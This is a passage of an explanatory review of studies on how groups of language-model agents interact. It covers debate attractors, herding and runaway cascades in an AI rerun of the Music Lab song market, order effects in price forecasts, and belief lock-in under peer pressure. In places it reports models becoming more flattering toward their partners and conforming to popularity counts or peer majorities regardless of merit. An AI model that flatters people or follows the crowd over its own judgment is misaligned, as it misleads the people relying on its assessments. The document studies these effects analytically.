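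To compare the debates, Ko and Geiping turned every reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar content or style have embeddings that are close together. They then subtracted the average embedding for each topic from the replies on that topic, so that a reply about zoos and a reply about corporate tax could be close together if they differed from other replies on their topics in the same way. A model's end point is the position of its last reply.

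### Does each model have its own region?

In self-play, the models started close together and moved apart over the 20 turns. Ko and Geiping measure this separation with a "basin separation" score, which is the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance between the model's end points and their own centre. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. All were above 1, which Ko and Geiping take as evidence that each model has its own region.

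This inference is mistaken, because the score exceeds 1 even when there is no separation. The numerator compares individual end points, so it already includes the scatter of both models as well as the distance between their centres:

score = (distance between centres² + scatter of A + scatter of B) / scatter of A

Two models with the same centre and the same scatter would have a score of 2. Four of the eight models score below that.

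The paper also divides the variation between the models' centres by the variation within one model, and this ratio supports the claim better. Across all 384 dimensions, it is above 2 for three models and below 1 for the other five. But in the two dimensions along which self-play replies vary most, it is above 5 for all eight. The models do seem to finish in different places, though they differ mainly along a few directions and the regions are broad.

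Two controls make it unlikely that these regions come from the debate format or from chance. When Ko and Geiping replaced the opposing roles with two neutral "discussants", the models still moved apart. When they repeated selected self-play debates with three random seeds, which vary the choice of words, the repeats ended in comparable regions. Results were also broadly similar with a different embedding.

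### Measuring who moves towards whom

Suppose that models A and B finish 10 units apart when each debates itself. When they debate each other, A finishes 1 unit closer to B's usual end point, and B finishes 3 units closer to A's. They are now 6 units apart. Ko and Geiping's main measures describe this as follows:

| Measure | What it describes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair contraction | How much of the gap has closed | 1 − 6/10 | 40% |
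| Partnerward pull on A | How far A moved towards B, as a share of the gap | 1/10 | 0.1 |
| Partnerward pull on B | How far B moved towards A, as a share of the gap | 3/10 | 0.3 |
| Dominance of A over B | Pull on B minus pull on A | 0.3 − 0.1 | 0.2 |

Real end points also move sideways. If B also moved 4 units at right angles to the line between them, the pull on B would still be 0.3, but the final distance would be √(6² + 4²), or about 7.2, so contraction would fall to 28 per cent. Ko and Geiping call this sideways movement "off-axis drift", which here would be 4/10, or 0.4.

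On average, the gap between two models closed by 23.6 per cent in mixed-play. The pairs varied a great deal:

| Pair | Pair contraction | Dominant model | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68% | GPT-4o mini | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 53% | GPT-4o mini | 0.25 |
| Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.51 |
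| Nemotron and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | −1% | Gemini Flash | 0.33 |

The pairing of Nemotron and Haiku shows why one measure is not enough. Nemotron moved a long way in Haiku's direction, but the models also moved sideways and finished almost as far apart as they started. Grok and Qwen were paired twice, which provides a small check on reliability. Qwen was dominant both times, by 0.23 and 0.26, and the gap closed by 9 and 12 per cent.

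The models' average pull towards their partners gives a rough ranking, from the most resistant to the most easily moved:

| Model | Average partnerward pull | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 | 5 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 5 |
| Nemotron | 0.59 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | 1 |

### How much of this is influence?

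Some of the contraction would probably occur even if neither model affected the other's style, because the mixed-play end points come from the same conversation, while the self-play end points come from two separate ones. Two models that have just been arguing about the cost of college will write more similar replies than two models whose separate debates have moved to different parts of the topic. A useful baseline would compare the last replies of two copies of the same model in one debate with those of two copies in separate debates.

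The pull towards partners has a similar problem. If debates ended at random points and partners had no influence, A's end point in self-play, A's end point in mixed-play and B's end point in self-play would form a roughly equilateral triangle, because three random points in 384 dimensions are typically about equally far apart. A's mixed-play end point would then be level with the midpoint of the line between the two self-play end points, at a distance of 0.87 times that line's length. Chance alone would therefore produce a pull of 0.5 and an off-axis drift of 0.87. The models' averages range from 0.27 to 0.67 for pull and from 0.73 to 0.89 for drift.

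This is an extreme case, since repeated debates did finish in similar regions, but it means that a pull of about 0.5 is weak evidence of influence. Ko and Geiping estimated a baseline for the drift by substituting a model's self-play end point from another topic. The baseline was 0.75 and the observed average was 0.82, so most of the sideways movement reflects ordinary variation. They report no such baseline for the pull.

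The evidence that Haiku resists being moved is stronger than the evidence for the general finding. Random variation makes a model with widely scattered end points look more easily moved. Haiku's end points are much more scattered than those of Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini or Qwen, yet Haiku has the lowest pull of all. It was also more influential than each of its five partners, although its lead over Qwen was too small to rule out chance. The evidence that GPT-4.1 nano is especially malleable is much weaker, because it had only one partner and its end points were the most scattered of the seven models in mixed-play.

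Ko and Geiping also looked for changes in behaviour without relying on embedding distances. In self-play, Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, with an average score of 0.33, while Qwen came second with 0.12. Other models did this more when debating Haiku than when debating themselves. Models paired with GPT-4o mini, Qwen and Gemini Flash-Lite became more flattering instead. These changes are better evidence of influence than the pull, because they show which habit a model picks up and from which partner.

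The Haiku result also agrees with Anthropic's own tests. When copies of Haiku 4.5 were free to discuss anything, they made the conversation itself their main topic half of the time. When the task was a debate about public policy, Haiku 4.5 still commented on the conversation more than any other model did. Two research teams found the same habit using different prompts and methods, which suggests that it comes from the model rather than from either experiment.

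Models that picked up each other's style did not necessarily compromise on the issue. The agents filled in a questionnaire about the topic after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

### Are these attractors in the strict sense?

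An end point is an attractor in the strict sense only if conversations approach it from different starts and return to it after being disturbed. There is reasonable evidence for the first condition. Opus 4 reached the spiritual stage from several open prompts and, less often, from unrelated tasks. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the models separated across topics, roles and random seeds.

Ko and Geiping's debates may not have settled by turn 20. Haiku 4.5 was still commenting on the conversation at that point, but about 65 per cent of its free conversations with itself had collapsed into emoji by turn 30. The prompts were very different, so the debates might never have gone the same way, but the models' behaviour could still have changed after turn 20. In the "hi" test, Mythos Preview's replies began to shrink only after dozens of turns of increasingly elaborate stories. Running the debates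 for another 20 or 40 turns would show whether the models stay in their regions.

There is no evidence that these conversations return to the same end state after a disturbance. Mixed-play doesn't test this, because the new partner stays for the whole debate and the test requires a brief disturbance. The experimenter would have to let two copies of Haiku settle, replace one with GPT-4o mini for a couple of turns, and then put the original back. For Opus 4, it would be enough to ask an ordinary factual question once the conversation had reached emoji or silence. As in Kaplanski's experiment, some conversations should run undisturbed for comparison.

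If two copies of Opus 4 in the bliss state were asked about train times, they might answer and drift back to cosmic unity within ten turns, as they would if the state were an attractor. They might also carry on discussing trains. In that case, the bliss state would have lasted only because nothing had interrupted it, and the conversation would stay on the new topic until something else changed it.

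## Song recommendations in parallel worlds: measuring path dependence

Two conversations with the same opening can end differently by chance. In a large population, these differences might cancel out, or they might build on one another, so that the first few agents' choices determine what hundreds of later agents do. To find out which happens, a researcher needs several copies of the same population that develop independently. Sociologists ran an experiment of this kind with people twenty years ago.

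### The Music Lab

Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, explain the idea with Harry Potter. Eight publishers rejected the first book before it sold millions of copies. Its success could be put down to its appeal to readers or to luck. To find out which, one would have to rerun history from publication day several times. If the book succeeded every time, its own qualities would explain the success, but if it succeeded only sometimes, chance had a part in it.

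Nobody can rerun a real market, so Salganik, Dodds and Watts built an artificial one for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their website, the Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people and assigned each visitor at random to one of nine "worlds". In the eight influence worlds, visitors could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. In the ninth, the independent world, they saw no counts. They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random positions on a grid, then with the songs in a single list, which was sorted by downloads in the influence worlds.

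When people could see the counts, popular songs became more popular, and which songs became popular varied more between worlds. Sorting the list by popularity strengthened both effects. Visitors had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the current top song when it was somewhere in the grid, and almost 50 per cent when it was at the top of the list. Songs that did best in the independent world rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

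### One agent's turn

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, rebuilt the Music Lab for language models. They tested 13 models, each in its own populations. The 48 songs were new, made with the music generator Suno so that no model could have met them in training, and the agents received titles and lyrics but no sound. Each model had 17 worlds:

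| Condition | Worlds | Agents in each | Recommendation counts | Order of titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | hidden | random |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | shown | random |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | shown | most recommended first |

There are 168,480 agents in all. Each acts once and has a persona made up of an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music.

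Suppose that agent 31 in a strong-influence world has the persona of a 22-year-old Canadian woman who likes folk and jazz. Its first prompt lists the 48 titles with their counts and asks it to choose exactly four to read. The second prompt gives the lyrics of those four, again with the counts, and asks for a yes or no on recommending each. The titles below come from the experiment, but the numbers are invented:

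| Song | Count agent 31 sees | What agent 31 does | Count agent 32 sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight Laundry | 9 | reads, says no | 9 |
| Neon Garden | 9 | reads, says yes | 10 |
| Broken Clock | 7 | reads, says yes | 8 |
| Velvet Web | 2 | reads, says no | 2 |
| Cactus in the Rain | 0 | does not read | 0 |

Agent 32 now finds "Neon Garden" alone at the top. "Cactus in the Rain" stays at zero however good its lyrics are, because agent 31 never opened it. A high count can therefore help a song in two ways, by getting agents to read it and by making them more likely to say "yes" once they have.

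The agents exchange no messages and gain nothing by agreeing, so a reward for matching, which complicates the naming game, cannot explain any herding here. It also means that a song everyone recommends is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because no agent has a reason to want the others to conform.

### Why divergence is not enough

Hashemi and colleagues compare each influence world with the independent one using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

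*D* = Σᵢ *p*(*i*) log [*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*)]

Here *p*(*i*) is song *i*'s share of all recommendations in the influence world, and *q*(*i*) is its share in the independent world. Both shares are calculated after adding half a recommendation to every song's count, so that no share is zero. For example, suppose three songs have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the independent world and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in the influence world. With natural logarithms, the three terms are −0.183, −0.081 and 0.659, so *D* is 0.395. If the two worlds had the same shares, *D* would be 0.

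A large divergence shows that seeing the counts changed what the population recommended, but not that history mattered. If all eight influence worlds ended with shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, each would have a divergence of 0.395, but a ninth world would presumably end the same way. This happened with the Llama 3 populations in the naming game, which all settled on M. They ended far from the independent baseline, but there was no variation between runs for history to explain.

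Path dependence shows up when matched worlds differ from one another. Suppose that one song ends with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 in three worlds. The differences between pairs of worlds are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and their mean is 0.33. This is the song's unpredictability. With eight worlds there are 28 pairs, and Hashemi and colleagues average over all of them, then over the 48 songs:

*U* = (1/48) Σᵢ mean |*p*ⱼ(*i*) − *p*ₖ(*i*)|

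where *j* and *k* are two different worlds.

Two groups of 720 agents would differ slightly even if no agent saw any counts. To measure this, Hashemi and colleagues split the independent world at random into two halves of 720, compared them, and repeated this 1,000 times. They took this method from the Music Lab, where the independent world also had twice as many people as each of the others. The influence worlds all have the same model, songs, instructions and way of generating personas, so if they differ by more than the random halves do, the feedback must have magnified differences in who came first and what they happened to choose. Pólya's urns likewise start identical and settle on different mixtures.

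### How far the worlds drifted apart

The average values of *U* look tiny because 48 songs share the recommendations. Multiplying *U* by 24 gives a more intuitive figure, the share of one world's recommendations that would have to move to other songs to match another world. (The multiplier is half of 48 because each move changes two songs' shares.) The figures for reasoning models below follow from the averages that Hashemi and colleagues report for the other groups:

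| Condition and models | Mean divergence | Mean unpredictability | Recommendations that would have to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong influence, 5 reasoning models | 0.50 | 0.015 | 37% |
| Strong influence, 8 other models | 1.62 | 0.029 | 70% |
| Strong influence, all 13 | 1.19 | 0.024 | 57% |
| Independent, all 13 | – | 0.003 | 7% |

All 13 models diverged from their baseline and became more unpredictable under both weak and strong influence. Under weak influence, every agent saw the titles in a different random order, so the counts alone must have caused the effect.

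Sorting the titles raised divergence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, and unpredictability in every model except Gemini 3 Flash. This comparison is harder to interpret because sorting also gives popular songs a better position. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews later experiments with people that tried to separate the effect of position from that of social influence. One found that position had twice the effect of social influence, and another found that ranking raised unpredictability more than social influence did.

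List position seems to affect most of the language models less than it affects people. In the independent worlds, they chose about equally often from every part of the list, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini leaned modestly towards the top. But even a slight lean could matter once popular songs occupy the top places. Hashemi and colleagues suggest listing the *least* recommended songs first. A preference for the top of the list would then favour unpopular songs, while a response to popularity would still favour popular ones.

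The effect does not depend on agents choosing very randomly. When Hashemi and colleagues lowered the temperature of the eight non-reasoning models from 1.0 to 0.7, mean divergence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced mean divergence from 1.19 to 0.75 and unpredictability from 0.024 to 0.020. Something similar may have happened with people. In a third Music Lab experiment, Salganik and Watts found that 2,930 older participants listened to twice as many songs as the earlier visitors, and that their worlds differed less. An appealing song is less likely to go unnoticed when everyone tries more songs.

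### How early the outcome is settled

Hashemi and colleagues also checked how well the first 30 agents in a world predicted the recommendations of the other 690. They compared this with how well a song's appeal, meaning its share in the independent world, predicted its share under influence. Both figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Model | Weak influence: appeal | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: appeal | Strong influence: first 30 |
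|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

The first 30 agents were the better predictor for all 13 models under strong influence and for all but GPT-5 under weak influence. With Gemma 3 4B and a sorted list, the ranking after 30 agents was almost the same as the final ranking.

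These correlations need to be interpreted with care because early and late agents run on the same model and would agree to some extent even if the counts were hidden. For GPT-5, appeal predicts the outcome about as well as the early choices do, so the early choices may partly reflect appeal. That cannot be true of Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, where appeal predicts almost nothing. But even a correlation of 0.998 could occur if agents in all eight worlds had converged on the same unexpected songs, and only the differences between worlds rule this out.

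### Whether later choices correct earlier ones

An early lead need not last. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (Van de Rijt, 2019) gives an example with two options. On their own, only 15 per cent of people would choose A over B, but by luck 95 per cent of the first group choose A. If the second group's choices fall halfway between its own taste and the first group's choices, 55 per cent choose A. With groups of equal size, A's overall share is then 75 per cent, so 45 per cent of the third group choose A, and the lead keeps shrinking. A's lead can lock in only if people choose A at least as often as their predecessors did. In De Marzo's majority game, the same comparison determined whether a slight majority grew or disappeared.

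Van de Rijt tested this on the Music Lab data by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 influence worlds, the later half matched the independent ranking better than the earlier half did. The later match was nearly as good as that of a random sample of the independent world's own downloads. He also ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices between two options. In every trial, the option that most people preferred independently started behind but ended up ahead.

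This complicates the original finding. Salganik and colleagues noted that inequality and unpredictability were fairly stable by the end, and concluded that more participants would probably not have changed the results much. Both observations can be correct, because total downloads include all the early ones and so change slowly when later visitors choose differently. The human worlds did depend on their history, but that dependence might eventually have faded.

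Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's test to their agents. The changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues call these histories "runaway cascades", but accept that they might still have corrected themselves in longer runs.

However, a change of zero can mean that there was little error to correct, as with GPT-5, whose worlds stayed close to the independent ranking. For Gemma 3 4B, whose worlds were far from that ranking, it would mean that the error persisted. Van de Rijt's comparison with random samples from the independent world would help to distinguish these cases, because it shows how much each model could have improved.

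It is unclear why people correct themselves more reliably. Van de Rijt suggests that the first visitors missed many good songs because they sampled only a few. Later visitors used the counts to decide what to hear, and since popular songs tended to be good, they found better songs to download. This works only if people still judge a song for themselves after hearing it. An agent sees the count again beside the lyrics when it decides whether to recommend the song. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, referred to popularity in every log from the influence worlds.

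### More capable models herd less

The five reasoning models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash and two sizes of GPT-5. Under strong influence, four of them diverged less than every non-reasoning model. The exception was GPT-5 nano, a small model, which suggests that factors other than reasoning also affect divergence.

Hashemi and colleagues therefore also ranked the models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score from tests of coding, science and other skills. Models with higher scores tended to diverge less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence (−1 would mean that the two rankings are exact opposites) and −0.55 under weak influence, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correlation between score and unpredictability relative to each model's own baseline was about −0.7 in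 both conditions.

With 13 models, it is hard to say what causes this. The reasoning models average 32 on the index and the others 11, so the effect of reasoning is hard to separate from that of general ability. Three of the lowest scores also belong to one family, Gemma 3. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off would be more informative.

None of the 13 models is among the strongest of late 2026. If the trend continues, newer models should herd less on this task, though they may not stop altogether. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest score of the group, 48, but under weak influence the choices of its first 30 agents still predicted the outcome much better than the songs' appeal did.

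### Why the human comparison is only a rough one

Mean divergence among the models was about nine times the figure for Music Lab visitors under weak influence, and four times under strong influence. All 13 models were also more unpredictable than people under weak influence, although GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly below them under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data as a qualitative benchmark, because the two experiments differ in many ways:

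| | Music Lab visitors | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | recordings by real, unknown bands | lyrics of newly generated songs |
| Choice | download a song for oneself | recommend a song to others |
| Songs sampled | as many as the visitor likes | exactly four |
| Layout under weak influence | grid | list |

Any of these differences could change how much people or agents rely on popularity counts. Someone who only reads a song's lyrics may be less sure whether they like it than someone who hears it, and so more open to influence. Visitors download songs for themselves, but an agent that has to recommend songs to others might reasonably treat popularity as evidence of what others like.

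The rule of four songs copies the human average, but visitors varied widely. According to the Music Lab's supporting material, the median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none. This particularly affects the comparison of early choices, because 30 visitors to a weak-influence world made about 35 downloads in total, fewer than one per song, whereas 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. The early human choices are therefore a noisier signal, which may partly explain why they predicted later downloads so poorly, with a correlation of 0.32.

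Some differences could instead make the gap between agents and people look smaller than it is. People had a much stronger preference for the top of the list, so part of their apparent herding under strong influence may come from not scrolling down. Giving people the same lyrics, list and yes-or-no question as the agents would test this.

### Price histories that should not matter

In the song experiment, the agents' own choices create the history, but a researcher can also impose one. In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 50 GPT-5 agents the same six prices in different orders, in a game where the past is irrelevant according to economic theory.

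The game resembles deciding whether to go to a conference. An agent's payoff is θ + β*N* − *p*, where θ is what the trip is worth to the agent if nobody else goes, *N* is the number of others who attend, β is the value the agent gets from each of them (the "network effect") and *p* is the price. Take six scholars with θ from 1 to 6, a price of 4.4 and β = 0.5. If scholars 3 to 6 go, scholar 3 meets three others and gets 3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1, so the trip is worthwhile. Scholar 2 would meet four others and get 2 + 2 − 4.4 = −0.4, so it stays at home. If the scholars expect these four to attend, the expectation comes true, and economists call this a fulfilled expectation equilibrium. Each scholar can work it out from today's price without knowing yesterday's.

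Liu and colleagues asked their agents to forecast attendance at each price. The agents could remember either a little or a lot of what had happened at earlier prices. The table shows the typical error, measured as the root mean square distance from the equilibrium, in a population of 50:

| Order of prices | β = 0.25, short memory | β = 0.25, long memory | β = 0.75, short memory | β = 0.75, long memory |
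|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Swinging, ever closer to the middle | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Swinging, ever further from the middle | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

Agents with no history had errors of 6.7 and 14.0. Errors were much lower when agents had a long memory of steadily rising or falling prices, but a short memory of swinging prices made forecasts worse than having no history. The last two rows contain the same prices in reverse order, yet with a long memory and β = 0.75 the errors are 13.9 and 9.1.

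When the network effect is strong, theory allows a small range of correct expectations. At a price of 39.99, for example, if everyone expects the same total attendance, any figure from 37 to 40 would prove correct. But this range is too narrow to explain errors of 9 or 14.

This result is less secure than the song experiment's for two reasons. First, Liu and colleagues analyse 7,800 forecasts, which equals 50 agents times six prices times 26 conditions, so each condition was run only once. Without matched worlds, we can't tell how much the error would change if the same order were run again. Second, the error is averaged over all six rounds, including the first, when agents have no history. Agents without history guessed too low at low prices and too high at high ones, so an order that opens with an extreme price may begin with a large error before memory can have any effect.

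*How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025), a smaller companion experiment, addresses the lack of repetition by running each price order ten times with six agents, using Alibaba's Qwen models. When the network effect was weak, forecasts moved towards the equilibrium if prices rose or fell steadily, but not if they came in random order. An experiment could isolate the effect of order by giving several groups the same past rounds in different sequences, then asking all of them for a forecast at the same new price.

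## Why a settled pattern can be hard to reverse

The counts in the song experiment could only rise, so an early lead stayed visible. Agents can drop a belief, but with hysteresis, removing whatever made them adopt it isn't enough to make them drop it. Two 2026 experiments examine how groups of agents respond to changing pressure. One raises and lowers the number of agents that insist on a claim, and the other changes what agents earn.

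### Taking up a claim and keeping it

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) first tested agents individually in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. Each agent ran on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, and played "Morgan", a reasonable person who tends to accept what enough trusted peers accept unless it is clearly false. Each prompt included a forecast that the model could not check, such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston". It also gave the number of Morgan's ten peers who had accepted the forecast, added that the others had "not weighed in", and asked for one word, ADOPT or DECLINE.

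Banerjee and Moghaddas calculated the chance of adoption from the model's scores for the two words, using the same formula as Flint and colleagues in the naming game, with a temperature of 1. As the number of endorsing peers rises from 0 to 10, the chance follows an S-shaped curve. The first endorsements have little effect, and then a few more make adoption likely. The threshold is the number of peers at which the chance passes 50 per cent. With a second model, Mistral 7B, it was 2.1 peers for 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. Adoption also depended on who the peers were. Qwen agents accepted a plausible forecast from three meteorologists, but needed to hear it from more than nine people known for spreading rumours.

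*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) also found S-shaped curves, with very different thresholds. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when over 70 per cent of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini changed its opinion when only a minority did.

To study reversal, Banerjee and Moghaddas measured a second curve, the chance that an agent keeps a claim it already believes. The prompt told the agent that it believed the forecast, that some of its ten peers "still accept" it and that the others "have dropped it". The agent had to answer MAINTAIN or ABANDON.

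### Thirty agents under rising and falling pressure

Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 agents on a network with a few well-connected hubs. At each step, they converted the share of each agent's neighbours who believed the forecast to a count out of ten, so two believers among five neighbours counted as four out of ten. Undecided agents adopted the forecast with the probability the first curve gave for that count, and believers kept it with the probability from the second.

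The outside pressure came from permanent believers, who never abandoned the forecast. Their share rose from zero to 40 per cent of the group, or 12 agents, and then fell back to zero. The belief spread only once their share was substantial, but everyone then went on believing, even after the last permanent believer had gone.

On a graph of all believers against permanent believers, the upward and downward paths enclose a loop. Its area measures how much the group's state depends on the direction of change:

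| Forecast | Qwen, temperature | Mistral, temperature | Qwen, commuting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.065 |
| Borderline | 0.096 | 0.159 | 0.080 |
| Implausible | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.248 |

If a group jumped straight from no believers to all believers, the area would equal the share of permanent believers needed to trigger the jump. On that assumption, the Qwen temperature figures correspond to tipping points of roughly 7, 10 and 25 per cent.

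The loops widen because implausible forecasts are harder to establish, not because they are harder to remove. The path as pressure falls is the same in every case, with all agents still believing the forecast at zero pressure. Mistral scored 0.000 because its agents adopted the plausible forecast almost immediately, which left no gap between the two paths, but their agreement lasted as well as the others'.

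### Two outcomes, and the effect of clustering

In a separate experiment, 15 per cent of the agents started as believers and the forecast ranged from 15°C to 60°C. Plausible forecasts spread to all the agents, while implausible ones spread to few. A forecast between these extremes spread widely in some runs and stalled in others, even under the same conditions.

Banerjee and Moghaddas read the two outcomes as a sign of two stable states. But agents in this experiment could only adopt a belief, never abandon it, and each run lasted 15 steps. A run that ended with few believers may have stalled or needed more time. The outcomes are good evidence that chance events within a run matter, but weaker evidence for two stable states.

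The shape of the network also mattered near the tipping point. With a forecast of 36°C and six neighbours per agent, the mean final share of believers was 0.67 on clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of one another, and 0.43 on random ones. Each figure comes from 100 runs. The gap was smaller with Mistral, at 0.83 against 0.65.

Clustering helps a belief spread because it gives the same agent several believing neighbours. Suppose each agent on a ring is linked to the three nearest agents on each side, and three adjacent agents believe the forecast. The next agent along has three believers among its six neighbours, which counts as five out of ten. On a random network, the same three believers are usually linked to different agents, most of which have only one believing neighbour, or about two out of ten. With a threshold of four, the belief spreads on the ring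 and probably stalls on the random network.

Other studies found that network structure has little effect. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested eight models, including the two that Banerjee and Moghaddas used, and found that connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in a group's final average opinion. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models*, network structure had a minimal effect on consensus about medical statements.

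This result probably differs from Dhayalkar's because the agents hear about one another in different ways. Dhayalkar's agents respond to one neighbour's stated confidence at a time, so a cluster of believers cannot persuade them by its size. Banerjee and Moghaddas also chose a forecast close to the tipping point, where a little extra reinforcement can decide the outcome.

### How secure is the lock-in?

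The models have 3 and 7 billion parameters, very small by late-2026 standards, and the groups have 30 agents. Even with the same models, lock-in may not persist if the agents communicate differently. Dhayalkar added stubborn agents to simulated groups of 10,000, using response tables measured from the models. When 10 per cent of agents were stubborn, the average opinion moved by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stubborn agents prevented consensus instead of creating one, and with Qwen2.5-3B the share of runs that reached agreement fell from 91 to 17 per cent.

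The two curves also come from different prompts. Only the second prompt tells the agent what it already believes, and the two use different answer words, so a model that prefers the word MAINTAIN to ABANDON would appear to keep any belief. However, the second prompt describes non-believers as having dropped the claim, while the first describes them as silent, and this difference should make a belief harder to keep.

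Models probably do have some tendency to stick with their earlier choices. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities, gave it advice and asked again. The model changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. The direction of the change may also matter, since Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that moving a model from yes to no takes a different amount of pressure than moving it from no to yes.

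Keeping the rest of the prompt the same makes it easier to isolate the effect of already holding a view. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, randomly included or left out a line stating the agent's current answer, which separates this effect from that of the question. Fukushima also found that a claim's wording could move a group's tipping point. Reversing the wording showed that Llama 3.1 8B agents leaned towards whatever the claim asserted, whether or not it was true.

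The most important limitation is that the experiment removes support for a forecast without adding opposition. Once all 30 agents believe the forecast, a permanent believer that becomes an ordinary agent still believes it, so its neighbours see no change. The downward path therefore tests whether a unanimous group stays unanimous when nobody disagrees. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that consensus is "far harder to remove than to establish", but they never tried to remove it with dissenters. Kumaran and colleagues found that models give too much weight to advice that contradicts them, so dissenters might be quite effective.

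### What happens when opponents arrive

In their study of conformity, De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents to a group of 50 ordinary ones, using the same prompt throughout. They began with 30 stubborn agents on one side, gradually removed them, added up to 30 on the other side, and then reversed the process. With Gemma 3 27B and the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the group switched sides at different points in the two directions. With the same number of stubborn agents on the same side, the group's majority could therefore be on either side, depending on which side the stubborn agents had supported earlier.

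The ordinary agents had no memory and did not see their own current opinion, so a group can resist reversal even when its members have no attachment to the opinion they hold. Each agent adopts the majority opinion it sees, and the agents in that majority adopt it the same way.

Delay may explain some of the gap, since De Marzo and colleagues allowed only 50 update steps after each change, perhaps one per agent. Delay is less of a problem in their other tests. When 35 stubborn agents joined the same group and later left, the new majority remained. When the options were renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Groups that started with 95 per cent of agents on the less favoured side also tended to stay there when the majority formula predicted two stable states, and to move back to the favoured side when it predicted one.

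The formula also gives the size of the push needed in each direction. Take a majority force of β = 1.5. The table shows how many stubborn agents it takes to move a large group from option A to option B and back, as a percentage of the ordinary agents:

| Agents' own preference | From A to B | From B back to A |
|---|---|---|
| None (*h* = 0) | 10% | 10% |
| Mild preference for A (*h* = 0.1) | 19% | 2.5% |

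In both rows, the group stays on B after the stubborn agents leave, so reversing this requires a push in the opposite direction. That push is much smaller than the original one when it agrees with what the agents already prefer. An implausible forecast resembles the second row, because the agents accepted it against their inclination. If the formula applies to these agents, a few dissenters might be enough to reverse a belief that took many permanent believers to establish.

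The percentages are based on the assumption that everyone sees everyone else. They might be lower on a network, where Passaro and colleagues found that smaller committed minorities could overturn a word in most cases. De Marzo and colleagues found that rewording the prompt could change whether an opinion pair had one stable state or two.

### Twenty agents and two places to earn

Pressure can also come from rewards. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, to test how groups respond to rewards. Qian pre-registered the experiment by publishing the predictions and pass marks before the runs.

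Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15, over 18 rounds. The prompt told them what each position paid and where their neighbours were. There were three kinds of payment:

- a reward that rose steadily from nothing at position 0 to a peak at position 12, then fell;
- a control bonus at position 0, the target where the experimenter wanted the agents to go;
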